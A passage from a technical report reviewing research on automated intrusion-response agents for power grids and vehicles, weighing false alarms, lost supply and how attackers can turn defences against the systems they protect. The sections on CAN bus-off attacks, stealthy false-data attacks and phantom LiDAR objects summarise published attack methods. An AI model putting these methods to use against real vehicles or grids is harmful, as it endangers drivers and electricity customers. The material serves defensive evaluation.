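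$$10\,b > 3 \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad b > 0.3$$

where $b$ is the belief that the process is corrupted. If the beliefs are accurate, seven in ten resets made right at that threshold would hit a healthy process. Resets made at a stronger belief would be needless less often. This is a calculation from the table and not a reported result. Le and Stadler report total cost, which adds the damage from attacks to the cost of resets, and do not say how many resets were needless.

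The same assumption can lead the rule to leave an intruder on the supervisory machines. Suppose it is certain that an intruder has broken into the engineering workstation but has not yet studied the tank controls. The expected damage is 1.5 and the penalty for a reset is 2, so the rule does not trigger a reset. It triggers one only when there is at least a 25% chance that the intruder has studied the tank controls. The rule counts only one period of damage at a time, while the trained agent can learn that an intruder who has broken in will soon do worse.

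An agent trained on this table also learns its relative weights for different harms. A needless reset of a tank process carries the same penalty as nine seconds of corruption, which may be fair for a water tank but would be hard to defend for a turbine. The full reset has a penalty of 12, the sum of the penalties for the five separate resets, so the table adds nothing for losing both tanks and all the operator screens together, even though the operators could not then see what had gone wrong. A simple sum would understate the harm even more on a grid, where one outage can cause another.

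### Batteries that respond to an attack

Tests on power grids usually rely on published network models, in which a "bus" is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for large batteries, trained on models with 30 and 57 buses. An optimiser first finds the cheapest way to meet demand. A simulated adversary then cuts the output of up to four generators in whatever way does the most damage, and the controller sets the batteries to limit that damage.

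The method, called robust constrained reinforcement learning, trains the controller against the worst attack the adversary can find ("robust") and requires it to respect limits on voltage, line loading and the batteries ("constrained"). Early in training, a separate calculation replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. This correction fades out as training continues, while penalties for breaking a limit teach the controller to stay within the limits unaided.

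The trained controller stayed within all the limits in 500 test scenarios and took 0.21 milliseconds to choose an action. Its costs differed from the optimiser's benchmark by an average of 5.2% on the smaller network and 2.04% on the larger. In the attack the paper shows in detail, the voltage at the worst-affected bus fell from about 101% of nominal to 97%, and the batteries brought it back to 101%. The permitted range was 95% to 105%, so the voltage would have been acceptable without a response. The effect on the lines was more serious, as the flow on one line rose from a few tens of megawatts at most to about 252 megawatts, and the batteries reduced it to an acceptable level.

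Several assumptions made the controller's task easier. The adversary could attack only generators with a battery beside them, and could not attack the batteries. Each battery held 1,000 MWh, enough to run at full rated power for more than 12 hours, whereas many real grid batteries last two to four hours. After an attack, the controller received correct voltages from every bus. It did not have to detect anything, so the test could not produce a false response. No customer could lose supply, because the model requires a reserve generator to cover any shortfall from the others.

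The main argument for this controller is its speed. According to Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues, a conventional optimiser has 817 times this controller's computing burden, and a predictive controller has 14,805 times. If these ratios refer to running time, the slower methods take about 0.17 seconds and 3 seconds. A control room that polls its substations every 5 seconds would wait longer for the measurements than for either method to run.

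### Defences that act before any attack

Two defences published in October 2026 constantly change something in the grid, even when no one is attacking. They therefore disturb the grid all the time, whereas an isolation or a reset disturbs it only after an alarm.

*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for companies that coordinate many small generators and batteries as one power station. Such a company often has no map of the local grid. The defence makes small, secret changes to the output of some devices and looks for the matching voltage changes at others. If somebody is falsifying measurements or commands, the expected pattern is distorted or missing. A reinforcement-learning agent decides how large the changes should be, guided by a game-theoretic model of the attacker's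 likely actions.

Algikar and colleagues tested the system on a 13-bus network with seven devices and a 123-bus network with 62, scoring how well it told three types of attack apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Against an attacker whose behaviour changed over time, the best version scored 0.696 on the larger network, compared with 0.502 for random changes of fixed size. On the smaller network the scores were 0.650 and 0.606, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. The best version did about as well after the researchers switched some of the network's connections, which is encouraging because utilities often reconfigure their lines. But at a score near 0.7 the system still often confuses attack types, so an agent that matched its response to the type of attack would often pick the wrong one.

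The false-alarm rate in this design needs careful reading. Algikar and colleagues set it in advance, and they define it as the chance that the detector finds the secret pattern although an attack is under way. An operator would call that a missed attack. The chance of a false positive in the usual sense follows from their formulas:

$$P(\text{false positive}) = 1 - Q\!\left(Q^{-1}(P_{FA}) - \frac{s}{2}\right)$$

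Here $P_{FA}$ is the preset rate, $s$ is the strength of the pattern relative to the noise, and $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. With a preset rate of 5%, a pattern of strength 8 gives false positives in about 0.9% of harmless checks, and a pattern of strength 4 gives them in about 36%. Gentler changes to the power output disturb the grid less but can therefore produce many more false positives. The training penalises large voltage changes, but the tests did not measure false positives or breaches of the voltage limits.

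The other defence, from *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026), reconfigures the measurement system without changing the physical grid. It protects phasor measurement units, sensors that take precisely timed readings of voltage and current. Control-room software checks these readings against one another, but a skilled attacker can alter several consistently enough to pass. The defence shuffles the sensors' identities before the readings travel to the control room, so false values are assigned to the wrong sensors and are no longer consistent. Every three seconds, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how the control room should restore the order. The control room can use a secret key, which is fast, or predict what each sensor should read, which is slower but needs no key.

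On grid models with 14, 57 and 118 buses, the system detected just over 93% of the falsified sensors, and fewer than 3% of the injected values both reached their target and escaped detection. Haider and colleagues then moved the agent, without retraining it, to a real-time test rig with one physical sensor and 18 virtual ones, where it neutralised 290 of 342 attacked data frames (84.8%).

Haider and colleagues also used the rig to measure the delay the defence causes. After each shuffle, the grid's automatic generation control waited an average of 78 milliseconds for data under the new arrangement, and 383 milliseconds at worst. At the sensors' normal rate of 30 to 60 frames a second, the worst gap is 11 to 23 missed frames. A gap that long is tolerable for control that works over seconds but not for fast protection. They did not measure how the defence behaves without an attack, or whether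 it affects voltages or customers' supply.

### A checker for AI agents

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) studied errors by AI agents rather than cyberattacks, but it measured more of what matters for this report than the other grid studies did. In its simulation, one agent forecasts demand and renewable output, another estimates voltages, and a small language model decides how to use batteries and when to curtail renewable generators (order them to produce less). Every 15 minutes, a checker compares the agents' statements with measurements and the physics of the grid. If something looks wrong, it corrects the data, asks again or changes the action, without human approval. A cyber-defence agent must likewise judge from imperfect data whether to intervene.

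Bahi and Masrur set the checker to flag 5% of correct statements by mistake. It flagged 5.07% of them in periods without an injected error. In periods with one, it flagged 16.74%, because an error in one place disturbs the comparisons elsewhere. At the stricter setting they used in operation, an average of 85% of the flagged statements were correct in periods with at least one flag. Correcting a sound forecast does little harm, but a defence agent with the same error pattern that isolated every suspicious device would mostly isolate healthy ones, and most often during a real incident.

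The checker then controlled a model of a rural network with 97 buses over 16 test days. Without protection, 0.07% of the voltages were outside the permitted band, and one error pushed seven buses above the limit, to as much as 106.7% of nominal voltage. With the checker, no voltages were outside the band. Two much simpler detectors, connected to the same correction procedure, left only 0.0002% of voltages outside the band, so the correction procedure probably mattered more than the sophisticated detector.

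The comparison also shows how much renewable generation is lost by intervening when nothing is wrong. A controller that knew the true state of the grid curtailed 30.0 MWh of renewable energy over the test days, and the checker curtailed 32.7 MWh. A safety filter that adjusted every action without first looking for errors also prevented all the breaches, but it curtailed 50.0 MWh. Bahi and Masrur did not measure lost supply to customers.

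| Test | What the software changes | False responses | Voltage limits | Lost supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and Stadler | Supervisory machines and tank processes | Only as part of total cost | Not applicable | Interruption counted only as a fixed reset cost |
| Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues | Battery output | Not measured | Measured, none breached | Not measured |
| Algikar and colleagues | Output of small generators and batteries | Not measured | Breaches not measured | Not measured |
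| Haider and colleagues | Sensor identities | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Bahi and Masrur | Battery use and curtailment | False alarms measured | Measured, none breached | Only curtailed renewable energy |

### False data and manipulated alarms

In all these tests, the software relies on data that an attacker may be able to influence. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) treats attacks on the machine-learning models used in power systems as a risk of bringing AI into the grid.

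Haider and colleagues provide the clearest experimental case of a defence that helps the attacker. They tested the defence on the 14-bus model with an attacker who had obtained the secret key. With no defence, 30.63% of the false values reached their targets undetected. With a fifth of the sensors shuffled and the key compromised, the figure rose to 46.19%. The control room restored the order of the sensors incorrectly, which moved false values back to where the attacker wanted them.

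Shuffling more sensors removed this advantage but made the readings at the attacked positions too inaccurate for operators to trust. With 80% shuffled and the key compromised, only 8.68% of the false values succeeded undetected, but the error in the restored readings at those positions was about 98%, compared with 31% when there was no defence. The trained agent tended to shuffle roughly 70% to 75% of the sensors and, on two of the three models, to restore nearly nine in ten of them with the key. Restoring the rest by prediction should limit the damage, but Haider and colleagues leave a full test to future work.

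An attacker can also degrade the defence without the key. When an adaptive attacker trained against the agent, the share of undetected attacks stayed below 2.6%, but on the 57-bus model the error in the restored readings rose from about 32% to 58%. The detection rate does not measure this error, which can cause an automatic controller or a second agent using the restored readings to take the wrong action even when the defence has detected the attack.

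None of the three attackers in Le and Stadler's test tried to provoke a reset; the adaptive one only changed its route after a reset occurred. But the agent assesses the situation entirely from packet counts, which an intruder who can generate traffic can influence. Under the threshold rule, a false belief of just over 30% would be enough to interrupt a tank, even if the intruder never reached the controller. How easily an attacker could create that belief is an open question.

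The battery controller has a similar gap because Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues gave it only true readings. False readings could make it charge and discharge large batteries to correct a problem that did not exist. A checker like Bahi and Masrur's would catch some false data, but theirs mostly missed old messages that were consistent with one another and did poorly on slow drifts. Bahi and Masrur simulated these as mistakes by AI agents, but an attacker could produce much the same data on purpose.

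### What emulation cannot show about a live grid

A defence tends to perform worse outside the simulation it trained in. Haider and colleagues' defence had a detection rate of about 93% in simulation and 83.2% at the end of the session on the test rig. The rig's figure is a running average that started from zero, so low early values may explain part of the difference. A live grid would differ even more from the simulation, with unrecorded faults and sensors of different ages.

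Real equipment also behaves differently from its software copy. An emulated controller restarts cleanly and its new address reaches the machines that need it, but a real one may restart with old settings or not restart at all. The two tanks in Le and Stadler's plant have little effect on each other, whereas opening one breaker on a grid immediately shifts power onto other lines.

Le and Stadler generated their irregular background traffic at random, with each kind of activity independent of the others. At a utility, though, a single storm can lead to faults, emergency switching and engineers connecting unfamiliar laptops within the same hour. Traffic is then most unusual, and a needless isolation does the most harm. Algikar and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may perform worse after an abrupt change in load or a major reconfiguration of the network.

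More testing in the same emulation would not establish how often an agent would cause wrongful outages at a real site. Suppose a utility wants to be 95% sure that an agent causes less than one wrongful outage a year at a site. If such outages occur at random, it needs about three site-years without one, or roughly 26,000 hours. Fifty hours without one would show only, at the same confidence, that they happen less often than about once every 17 hours. A utility could collect 26,000 hours in under a week by running 200 emulated plants side by side, but they would contain only the kinds of traffic and faults that the designers thought to include.

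## Laboratory tests of intrusion response in vehicles

A car under attack usually leaves less time for a response than a power grid does, and rarely has anyone on board who could help. Carmakers plan to rely on vehicle security operations centres, where experts analyse data from a whole fleet and decide how to respond. Hamad and colleagues designed REACT, the response system in the earlier front camera example, because they expect such centres to respond too late. Each car can accumulate terabytes of data, and hundreds of cars in one district would have to send theirs over the same mobile network. An attacker may also target the connection. Once the data arrives, experts have to study it, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has warned that responding to a serious attack could take days or even weeks. Until the centre responds, the car runs either with the compromised component or without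 it.

Häckel, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles*, rebuilt the network of a real Seat Ateca, added anomaly detectors and connected it to a defence centre in the cloud. They then flooded the video stream between a camera and the infotainment system. The car's own equipment stopped the attack traffic in 257 to 328 milliseconds, while an automated response through the cloud took 2.2 to 2.7 seconds. Communication with the cloud took at most half a second of that, and moving a program to another of the car's computers took most of the rest.

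An automated remote centre can therefore be quite fast while the connection works. Human analysis stretches the reaction from seconds to days or weeks. In the earlier calculations, a forged steering command pushed a car out of its lane in about 0.75 seconds, and a forged acceleration command caused a collision after about 4.5 seconds. The response inside the Seat would meet both deadlines, but the cloud response would meet only the second.

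The faster response deleted the video stream from the network, which presumably removed the genuine picture along with the attack. Moving a program to another computer takes longer but can restore a lost function.

### How REACT chooses a response

Hamad and colleagues group their 33 responses by what an intrusion has done to the car, because a detector may notice the effects of a new attack without recognising the attack. The five outcomes are false information, disturbed timing, leaked information, an unavailable function and altered behaviour. Responses to leaked information include stronger authentication and network isolation, while those for an unavailable function include switching to a redundant source or entering a safe mode. Some responses, such as extra logging or dropping packets, apply to every outcome.

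REACT compares the cost of each response with the impact of the intrusion, using the two scores set out earlier. A third score estimates the benefit of the response:

$$b = w_S S + w_F F + w_O O + w_P P$$

The letters stand for the same categories as in the impact score, but here they measure how much the response helps in each category. This formula does not include the driving environment.

Hamad and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a response to an intrusion. One ranks responses by a weighted combination of cost and benefit. The other two use linear programming to find the response with either the highest benefit or the lowest cost, and they exclude any response that costs as much as the intrusion or more. The ranking method has no such limit and sometimes picked a response that cost more than the intrusion. The lowest-cost method kept choosing the same mild response even after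 it had failed. They therefore prefer the highest-benefit method for the main response. If its first choice is impossible, for example because the car has no backup sensor, REACT tries the next one, with "no action" as the last option.

The researchers tested REACT on the camera attack and on a second attack, which extracts information from the infotainment system of a stationary car as a first step towards reaching more critical units. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with about the processing power of a high-performance car chip, the slowest method took an average of 30 milliseconds to choose a response. Compiling the list of possible responses took another 4 milliseconds.

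These times cover only the decision. Hamad and colleagues did not restart any control unit in a moving car, and they assumed that the detector was always right. In the Seat, detection took between 80 and 247 milliseconds, so another 30 milliseconds would matter little. The test gives good evidence that a small computer can choose a response quickly, but very little evidence about the quality of its choices.

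### Why the right response depends on speed and traffic

Hamad and colleagues ran the camera and infotainment attack scenarios at 0, 50 and 100 km/h. The impact scores at these speeds were 200, 210 and 300 for the camera attack and 120, 130 and 220 for the infotainment attack, but each method chose the same response at every speed. They explain that the two attacks' fixed scores were already so high that speed made little difference, and suggest adjusting the weights.

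The rule already permits more disruptive responses as the car goes faster, and giving speed more weight would worsen this flaw. With every weight set to one, the most disruptive response possible has a cost of 200, so REACT would exclude it for the infotainment attack when the car is stationary but permit it at 100 km/h.

The choice should take the car's speed into account. Suppose restarting the acceleration control takes 1.4 seconds, the average time for moving a program between computers in the Seat. At 10 km/h in a car park, the car would travel 4 metres before the function returned, and it can simply stop before the restart. At 70 km/h it would travel about 28 metres, so the agent should keep the acceleration control running if it can, disregard the camera and slow the car using radar.

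The best response to an attack depends on traffic as well as speed. If the car brakes hard at 70 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by about 29 metres. The cars collide if they started 20 metres apart, but not if they started 40 metres apart. If the car instead slows at a gentle 2 m/s² and the driver behind brakes hard after the same delay, the gap shrinks by only about 3 metres. REACT's prototype does not consider the position of the car behind. Its designers say that the environment score could include nearby objects and road conditions, but a higher score would only raise the calculated impact of the attack, so the cost assigned to each response would also have to depend on the surroundings.

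After each response, REACT checks the detector to see whether the intrusion has ended. If it hasn't, REACT cuts the benefit scores of that response, for example from 100 to 10, and tries again. In the tests, the highest-benefit method then selected responses with lower benefits and higher costs. An attacker who keeps the alarm active could therefore push the system towards more disruptive actions.

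Hamad and colleagues considered attackers who learn to predict the system, so REACT randomly changes its weights by up to 20% after a successful response. In the camera scenario, the changes made no difference because safe mode scored so far above the alternatives that the highest-benefit method chose it every time. Larger changes would make REACT's behaviour harder for attackers to predict but also harder for engineers to check.

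### RAIL and the score for several weak signals

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Wasif and colleagues, describes a system called RAIL that changes the steering, braking or speed when the situation looks dangerous, whether or not it can identify an intrusion. It leaves the control units running.

RAIL watches three cues and gives each a value between 0 and 1. The curvature cue compares the path the car planned with the path it is following, so forged steering commands should raise it. The time-to-collision cue rises as the car closes in on an obstacle. The third cue measures how far the readings from the car's LiDAR, a sensor that finds distances with laser light, differ from normal ones. RAIL combines them into a risk score:

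$$R = 1 - (1 - w_1 r_1)(1 - w_2 r_2)(1 - w_3 r_3)$$

Here each $r$ is a cue and each $w$ its weight, and the weights add up to one. When $R$ exceeds a threshold, RAIL picks a protective action, such as a limit on steering or speed, and blends it with the command from the driving policy:

$$u = (1 - \alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\tilde{a}$$

The car executes $u$, a mixture of the policy's command $a$ and the protective version $\tilde{a}$, whose share $\alpha$ grows with the risk. A person can override $u$ at any time, and RAIL learns from these interventions.

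Wasif and colleagues write that "a single high-confidence anomaly" is enough to elevate the score. It does raise the score, but not by much. With three equal weights, one cue at its maximum gives

$$R = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) \approx 0.33$$

and all three together give

$$R = 1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 \approx 0.70$$

The weights are 0.3 for curvature, 0.4 for time to collision and 0.3 for LiDAR, and the score must exceed 0.3 to trigger a response. A curvature or LiDAR anomaly alone scores at most 0.3, even when it is certain, so it cannot trigger one. Only the time-to-collision cue, which Wasif and colleagues give as their example, can trigger a response alone, and it must exceed 0.75 to do so.

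The present weights work roughly like a rule that two detectors must agree, although one cue can be weak if the other is strong. For example, a curvature cue of 0.9 triggers a response if the time-to-collision cue is just above 0.1. On an empty road, however, forged steering could push the car off its path without any obstacle to raise the time-to-collision cue. Letting the weights add up to more than one would fix this, but then a single faulty sensor could also trigger the protective action.

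The time-to-collision cue equals $e^{-T/\tau}$, where $T$ is the time to impact and $\tau$ is an adjustable time scale. If $\tau$ is 3 seconds, an illustrative value, the cue would act alone only once it passes 0.75, when impact is less than 0.86 seconds away. At 50 km/h the car is then 12 metres from a stationary obstacle, but needs about 24 metres to stop at the hardest braking in the simulation. A longer time scale would warn earlier but cause more needless braking.

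### RAIL under simulated attack

Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and compared it with HAIM, an earlier method in which a human expert guides the driving policy. In one attack, an intruder added false steering or acceleration commands of up to half the full range, in bursts of 5 seconds every 30 seconds. In the other, false LiDAR readings created a phantom object 4 metres ahead of the car, on the same schedule.

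| Result | False commands: RAIL | False commands: HAIM | Phantom object: RAIL | Phantom object: HAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed without a collision or leaving the road | 68% | 62% | 80% | 77% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 34% | 65% | 11% | 20% |
| Attacked trips in which a person took over | 37% | 74% | 3% | 17% |

Without an attack, RAIL completed 85% of its trips. An attack counted as successful if the car crashed or left the road. The completion and attack-success rates probably have different denominators, since HAIM's two rates for false commands add up to 127%.

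RAIL roughly halved the success of both attacks. But the simulated intruder altered the commands before they reached RAIL's protective layer, so RAIL could correct them. An intruder on a real CAN bus might bypass that layer by sending false commands directly to the steering unit, a more difficult case that the simulation doesn't cover. RAIL also needed a person to take over in 37% of the trips with false commands, and a driverless car has nobody to do that.

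The test with phantom objects leaves out much of the harm that a defence could cause. It counted a needless emergency stop as a success for the attacker only if the car crashed or left the road, and the average speed in the simulator without attacks was 23 km/h. At that speed, a phantom object 4 metres away is 0.63 seconds from impact. In the example with a 3-second time scale, that is close enough for the time-to-collision cue, the only one that needs no confirmation, to trigger braking on its own. Wasif and colleagues do not report how often RAIL braked hard for nonexistent objects. In a second simulator, CARLA, RAIL completed only 41% of its trips even without an attack, slightly more than the methods they compared it with.

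### False alarms per hour

In the Seat, Häckel and colleagues made a rare measurement of how often a vehicle detector raises false alarms in ordinary operation. They monitored one stream of control messages and one video stream for eight hours without an attack and counted seven false alarms, or about 0.9 an hour. Six were on the control messages. If the alarms were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.35 and 1.8 an hour.

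A rate of 0.9 false alarms an hour means about 26 a month for someone who drives an hour a day. Häckel and colleagues judge that customers would not accept even one false warning or disabled function a month, and conclude that reducing false alarms matters more than catching every sign of an attack. A fleet of a million cars driven this much would produce nearly 900,000 false alarms a day, far more than any security centre could examine.

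The results also suggest that requiring two detectors to agree could reduce false alarms. All seven false alarms came from one of two detectors that watched the same streams from different switches, so this rule would have prevented them. Both detectors also raised hundreds of correct alarms during the video attack. However, eight hours without a joint false alarm does not rule out a rate of about one every three hours.

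Detecting attacks is harder for systems that judge each CAN message separately. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano tested five such detectors on recordings from a real car running on rollers. The detectors flagged between 384 and 966 of the 450,554 harmless messages and missed between 11% and 25% of the malicious ones. At those false-alarm rates, a bus carrying 2,000 messages a second, an assumed but realistic load, would produce roughly 6,000 to 15,000 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to combine many messages before acting, which would delay its response.

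Rates measured in the laboratory may not hold when people use the car differently. *can-train-and-test* (2023), which presents a set of CAN recordings for training detectors, notes that a parked car with its electronics on sends far fewer kinds of message than a moving one. A detector trained only on driving would probably raise many false alarms when the car is parked. The paper also warns that drivers who get used to false alarms may ignore a real alarm or switch the detector off.

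Raising the alarm threshold also makes it easier for a careful attacker to stay below it. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) demonstrates an attack that learns from recorded bus traffic which false measurements will look normal. The attack made a car leave its lane while every monitor's alarm rate stayed within 1.4 percentage points of its usual false-alarm rate. An agent that waits for an unusual number of alarms would have had no reason to act. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such an attack would cause more of the false alarms that Häckel and colleagues already found too frequent.

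### How an attacker can use the car's protection against it

An attacker who cannot control a car's brakes may still be able to fake the conditions that make the car automatically brake or shut something down. The clearest example involves a safety rule much older than cyber-defence agents.

Every control unit on a CAN bus keeps a count of its transmission errors. A failed transmission adds 8 and a successful one subtracts 1. Once the count exceeds 255, the unit disconnects itself from the bus. Engineers introduced this rule so that one defective unit could not block communication for the others. The disconnection has the same effect as an agent isolating a suspicious device.

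*Error Handling of In-vehicle Networks Makes Them Vulnerable* (Cho and Shin, 2016) showed how an attacker can use the rule to disconnect a healthy unit. An attacker who controls one unit interferes with another's transmissions. The healthy unit counts the resulting errors as its own and eventually disconnects from the bus. Each error adds far more to the count than a successful transmission removes, so the attack works even if some attempts fail. On a small test network, the attack took less than 0.2 seconds and succeeded in all 1,000 trials.

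Cho and Shin also connected their equipment to a stationary Honda Accord and a stationary Hyundai Sonata. They raised the error count of one of the Honda's own units in 13 of 15 attempts, and of one of the Hyundai's in 14 of 15. They did not disconnect those units, but they did disconnect a test unit that they had attached to each car's network. A car that loses a unit this way typically enters a "limp home" mode, with reduced engine speed and warning lights. If the unit is important enough, the car may later stop working altogether.

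A defence agent could easily make this attack worse. The errors look like those from a loose connection or a damaged wire, and they appear to come from the victim, so an agent that isolates the unit with the most errors would disconnect the victim even sooner. Message authentication does not help, because the interference corrupts the message before any receiver can check it.

Later work found further ways to exploit the rule. *Who Killed My Parked Car?* (2018) points out that a disconnected unit may rejoin the bus only when its software requests it, and that some units never send this request. An attacker could leave a parked car unable to start by causing errors for every active unit at once. Serag, Bhatia and colleagues (2021) built a tool that tests how CAN units behave under different error conditions and found three more weaknesses in the standard.

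Provoking a false alarm from a learned detector seems harder than avoiding detection. When Hossain and Moriano altered harmless messages, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, at most 1.8% raised a false alarm. When they altered malicious messages, some detectors missed nearly all of them. But at the 1.8% rate, an attacker sending 100 altered messages a second would still cause nearly two false alarms a second, and an agent that acts on a single alarm would respond almost at once.

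Attackers can also make a car brake without breaking into its network, either by creating a phantom LiDAR object or by sending a false message from another vehicle. Connected vehicles broadcast their position, speed and braking ten times a second. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, explains that a digital signature proves that a registered device sent the message but not that its content is true. A compromised car can therefore report an emergency stop that never happened, and automated cars behind it may brake.

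Ignoring suspicious messages would be dangerous too, since one of them might report a real emergency. Medam proposes an agent in each car that has 10 milliseconds to accept, drop or quarantine a message, or pass it to a roadside computer. The roadside computer then has another 50 milliseconds to compare reports from several vehicles and their sensors. Even at 110 km/h, a car travels less than 2 metres in those 60 milliseconds. On roads without roadside computers, though, the agent has to decide on its own. Medam reports no tests of the design, so the time limits are unproven targets.

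### Countermeasures and their limits

Cho and Shin proposed a remedy for their attack, in which a unit resets its error count if it detects 16 errors in a row and another unit then successfully sends a message under the first unit's identifier. Two units should never use the same identifier, so that message is strong evidence of an attack rather than an ordinary fault. In their test, the victim mostly stayed in its normal state and kept sending messages. But the bus still has to carry at least 16 failed attempts before the reset, and these can delay urgent messages from other units.

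*Concealing CAN Message Sequences to Prevent Schedule-based Bus-off Attacks* (2023) tries to stop the attack earlier by hiding the message schedule that an attacker needs to time the interference. *CAN Disabler* (2026) puts a hardware check inside each control unit to block transmissions the unit is not authorized to send. This would stop a hijacked unit at the source, without any decision to isolate the victim. But the check covers only the unit that contains it, so an attacker could still use an unprotected unit.

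Other designs repair a compromised unit. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) reviews earlier schemes that put a unit into safe mode and restart it, or restore its previous software. These schemes check each unit separately and do not share its status with the rest of the vehicle, so they cannot account for the state of the whole car when deciding whether to reboot. REACT has the same limitation when choosing between restarting a unit and leaving it on. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an automatic switch to a verified backup when the main system fails. An attacker who can trigger this switch benefits only to the extent that the backup is worse than the main system.

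Researchers have paid much less attention to keeping functions available than to keeping messages genuine. Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 papers on CAN security, 107 of which contributed defences. Of these, only 5 mainly protected availability, while 88 mainly protected the integrity of messages. Availability also had the highest share of easily repeated attacks without an effective defence. They also found that most of the causes of CAN's weaknesses apply to three newer vehicle networks, so a carmaker that replaces CAN may still have the same problems.

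## The record of automatic protection in power grids

Protective relays have disconnected lines and generators on live grids without human approval for more than a century, while laboratory tests of defence agents cover hours or days of operation. North American utilities report relay errors on the high-voltage grid to a common database, and official investigators have reconstructed the large blackouts to which automatic disconnection contributed.

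A relay has an easier task than a defence agent. It measures a physical quantity such as current, which a short circuit often raises to several times its normal value, whereas an agent has to infer hostile intent from more ambiguous data. A relay also follows fixed settings, so engineers can calculate beforehand how it will respond to a given fault. Natural causes of faults, such as lightning, do not adapt to those settings, but an attacker can learn what provokes an agent. If relays cause trouble despite these advantages, agents probably will too, but a good record for relays is weak evidence that agents would do well.

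### How often relays misoperate

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability rules for the high-voltage grid, counts three kinds of misoperation: a needless trip, a failure to trip and a trip that comes too late. It divides their number by the total number of times protection operated. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives the counts from which these rates follow:

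| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The decline is statistically significant, although much of the latest drop in the rate comes from the larger number of operations. The 1,085 misoperations in 2024 would have given a rate of 6.1% if there had been as many operations as in 2023. But more operations also mean more chances for misoperation, so the lower count is progress.

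Misoperation rates vary widely by region. In the Northeast, the rate rose from 8.3% to 12.3% in 2024, which NERC attributes partly to flooding and repeated misoperations on equipment still awaiting a fix. In Texas, the rate rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026).

Incorrect settings and relay failures are the most common causes across the continent. WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, attributes 41% of its 2024 misoperations to incorrect settings. In these cases the relay usually operates as it was set. Texas RE lists the cause of 17% of its 2025 misoperations as unknown, even though the devices have fixed settings. An agent that learned its behaviour is unlikely to be easier to investigate.

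Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found from NERC's data that needless trips are by far the largest category of misoperation. The high-voltage grid usually has another route for the power, so a needless trip often does not cut off any customers. A failure to trip is rarer but more dangerous, because the fault current keeps flowing until backup relays disconnect a wider area. The statistics probably miss some relays that cannot trip, because the defect may go unnoticed until the next fault.

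Needless trips do more harm when the grid is already in difficulty. MRO, the reliability body for the Midwest, reports that misoperations of two common protection schemes often follow a fault elsewhere on the network. These misoperations are more likely to cause several outages than those that occur without a fault.

About one relay operation in 18 is a misoperation, whereas 999 in 1,000 alarms were false in the earlier base-rate example. Relays misoperate roughly once a year for every 28 high-voltage circuits. To be 95% sure that a defence agent isolates a healthy site no more than once per 28 site-years on average, a utility would need about 84 site-years without a wrongful isolation. Even this standard may be too lax for a distribution grid, which NERC's figures do not cover, because a needless trip there often cuts off everyone further down the line.

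### August 2003: relays that mistook overload for a fault

Several relays can detect the same short circuit, so engineers make them act in sequence, a practice called protection coordination. A typical relay on a transmission line trips at once for a fault within about the nearest 80% of the line. It waits a few tenths of a second for a fault near the far end, and a second or more for a fault on the next line. If the relay closest to the fault works, the others don't trip and the smallest possible area loses its connection.

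Many of these relays estimate the distance to a fault from the ratio of voltage to current:

$$Z = \frac{V}{I}$$

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance $Z$, the ratio of voltage to current, falls. Heavy load has the same effect to a lesser degree. If the current doubles and the voltage drops to 90% of normal, $Z$ falls to 45% of its usual value, and a relay with a long reach may respond as if there were a fault on a distant line.

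The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the cascade to northern Ohio. Alarm software in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy failed shortly after 2 p.m., and the operators did not notice. Between 3:05 and 3:42, three high-voltage lines touched trees, and relays disconnected them. Their power moved to the remaining lines and overloaded them, and lower-voltage lines began to trip.

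At about 4:06 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a relay disconnected the line between the Sammis and Star substations in Ohio, although the line had no fault. High current and low voltage had reduced the impedance measured by the relay, $Z$, enough to trigger its backup setting. Similar relays then disconnected other lines in Ohio and Michigan, and the blackout spread through much of the northeastern United States and Ontario within about seven minutes. More than 260 power plants shut down, many of them because their own protection systems tripped.

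The first three trips were correct, because a line touching a tree is a real fault. The Sammis–Star relay also followed its settings, but it disconnected a line that could probably have carried the overload for a little longer. The task force found that cutting demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had about an hour to do so after the first trip, but they did not understand what was happening because their alarms were not working.

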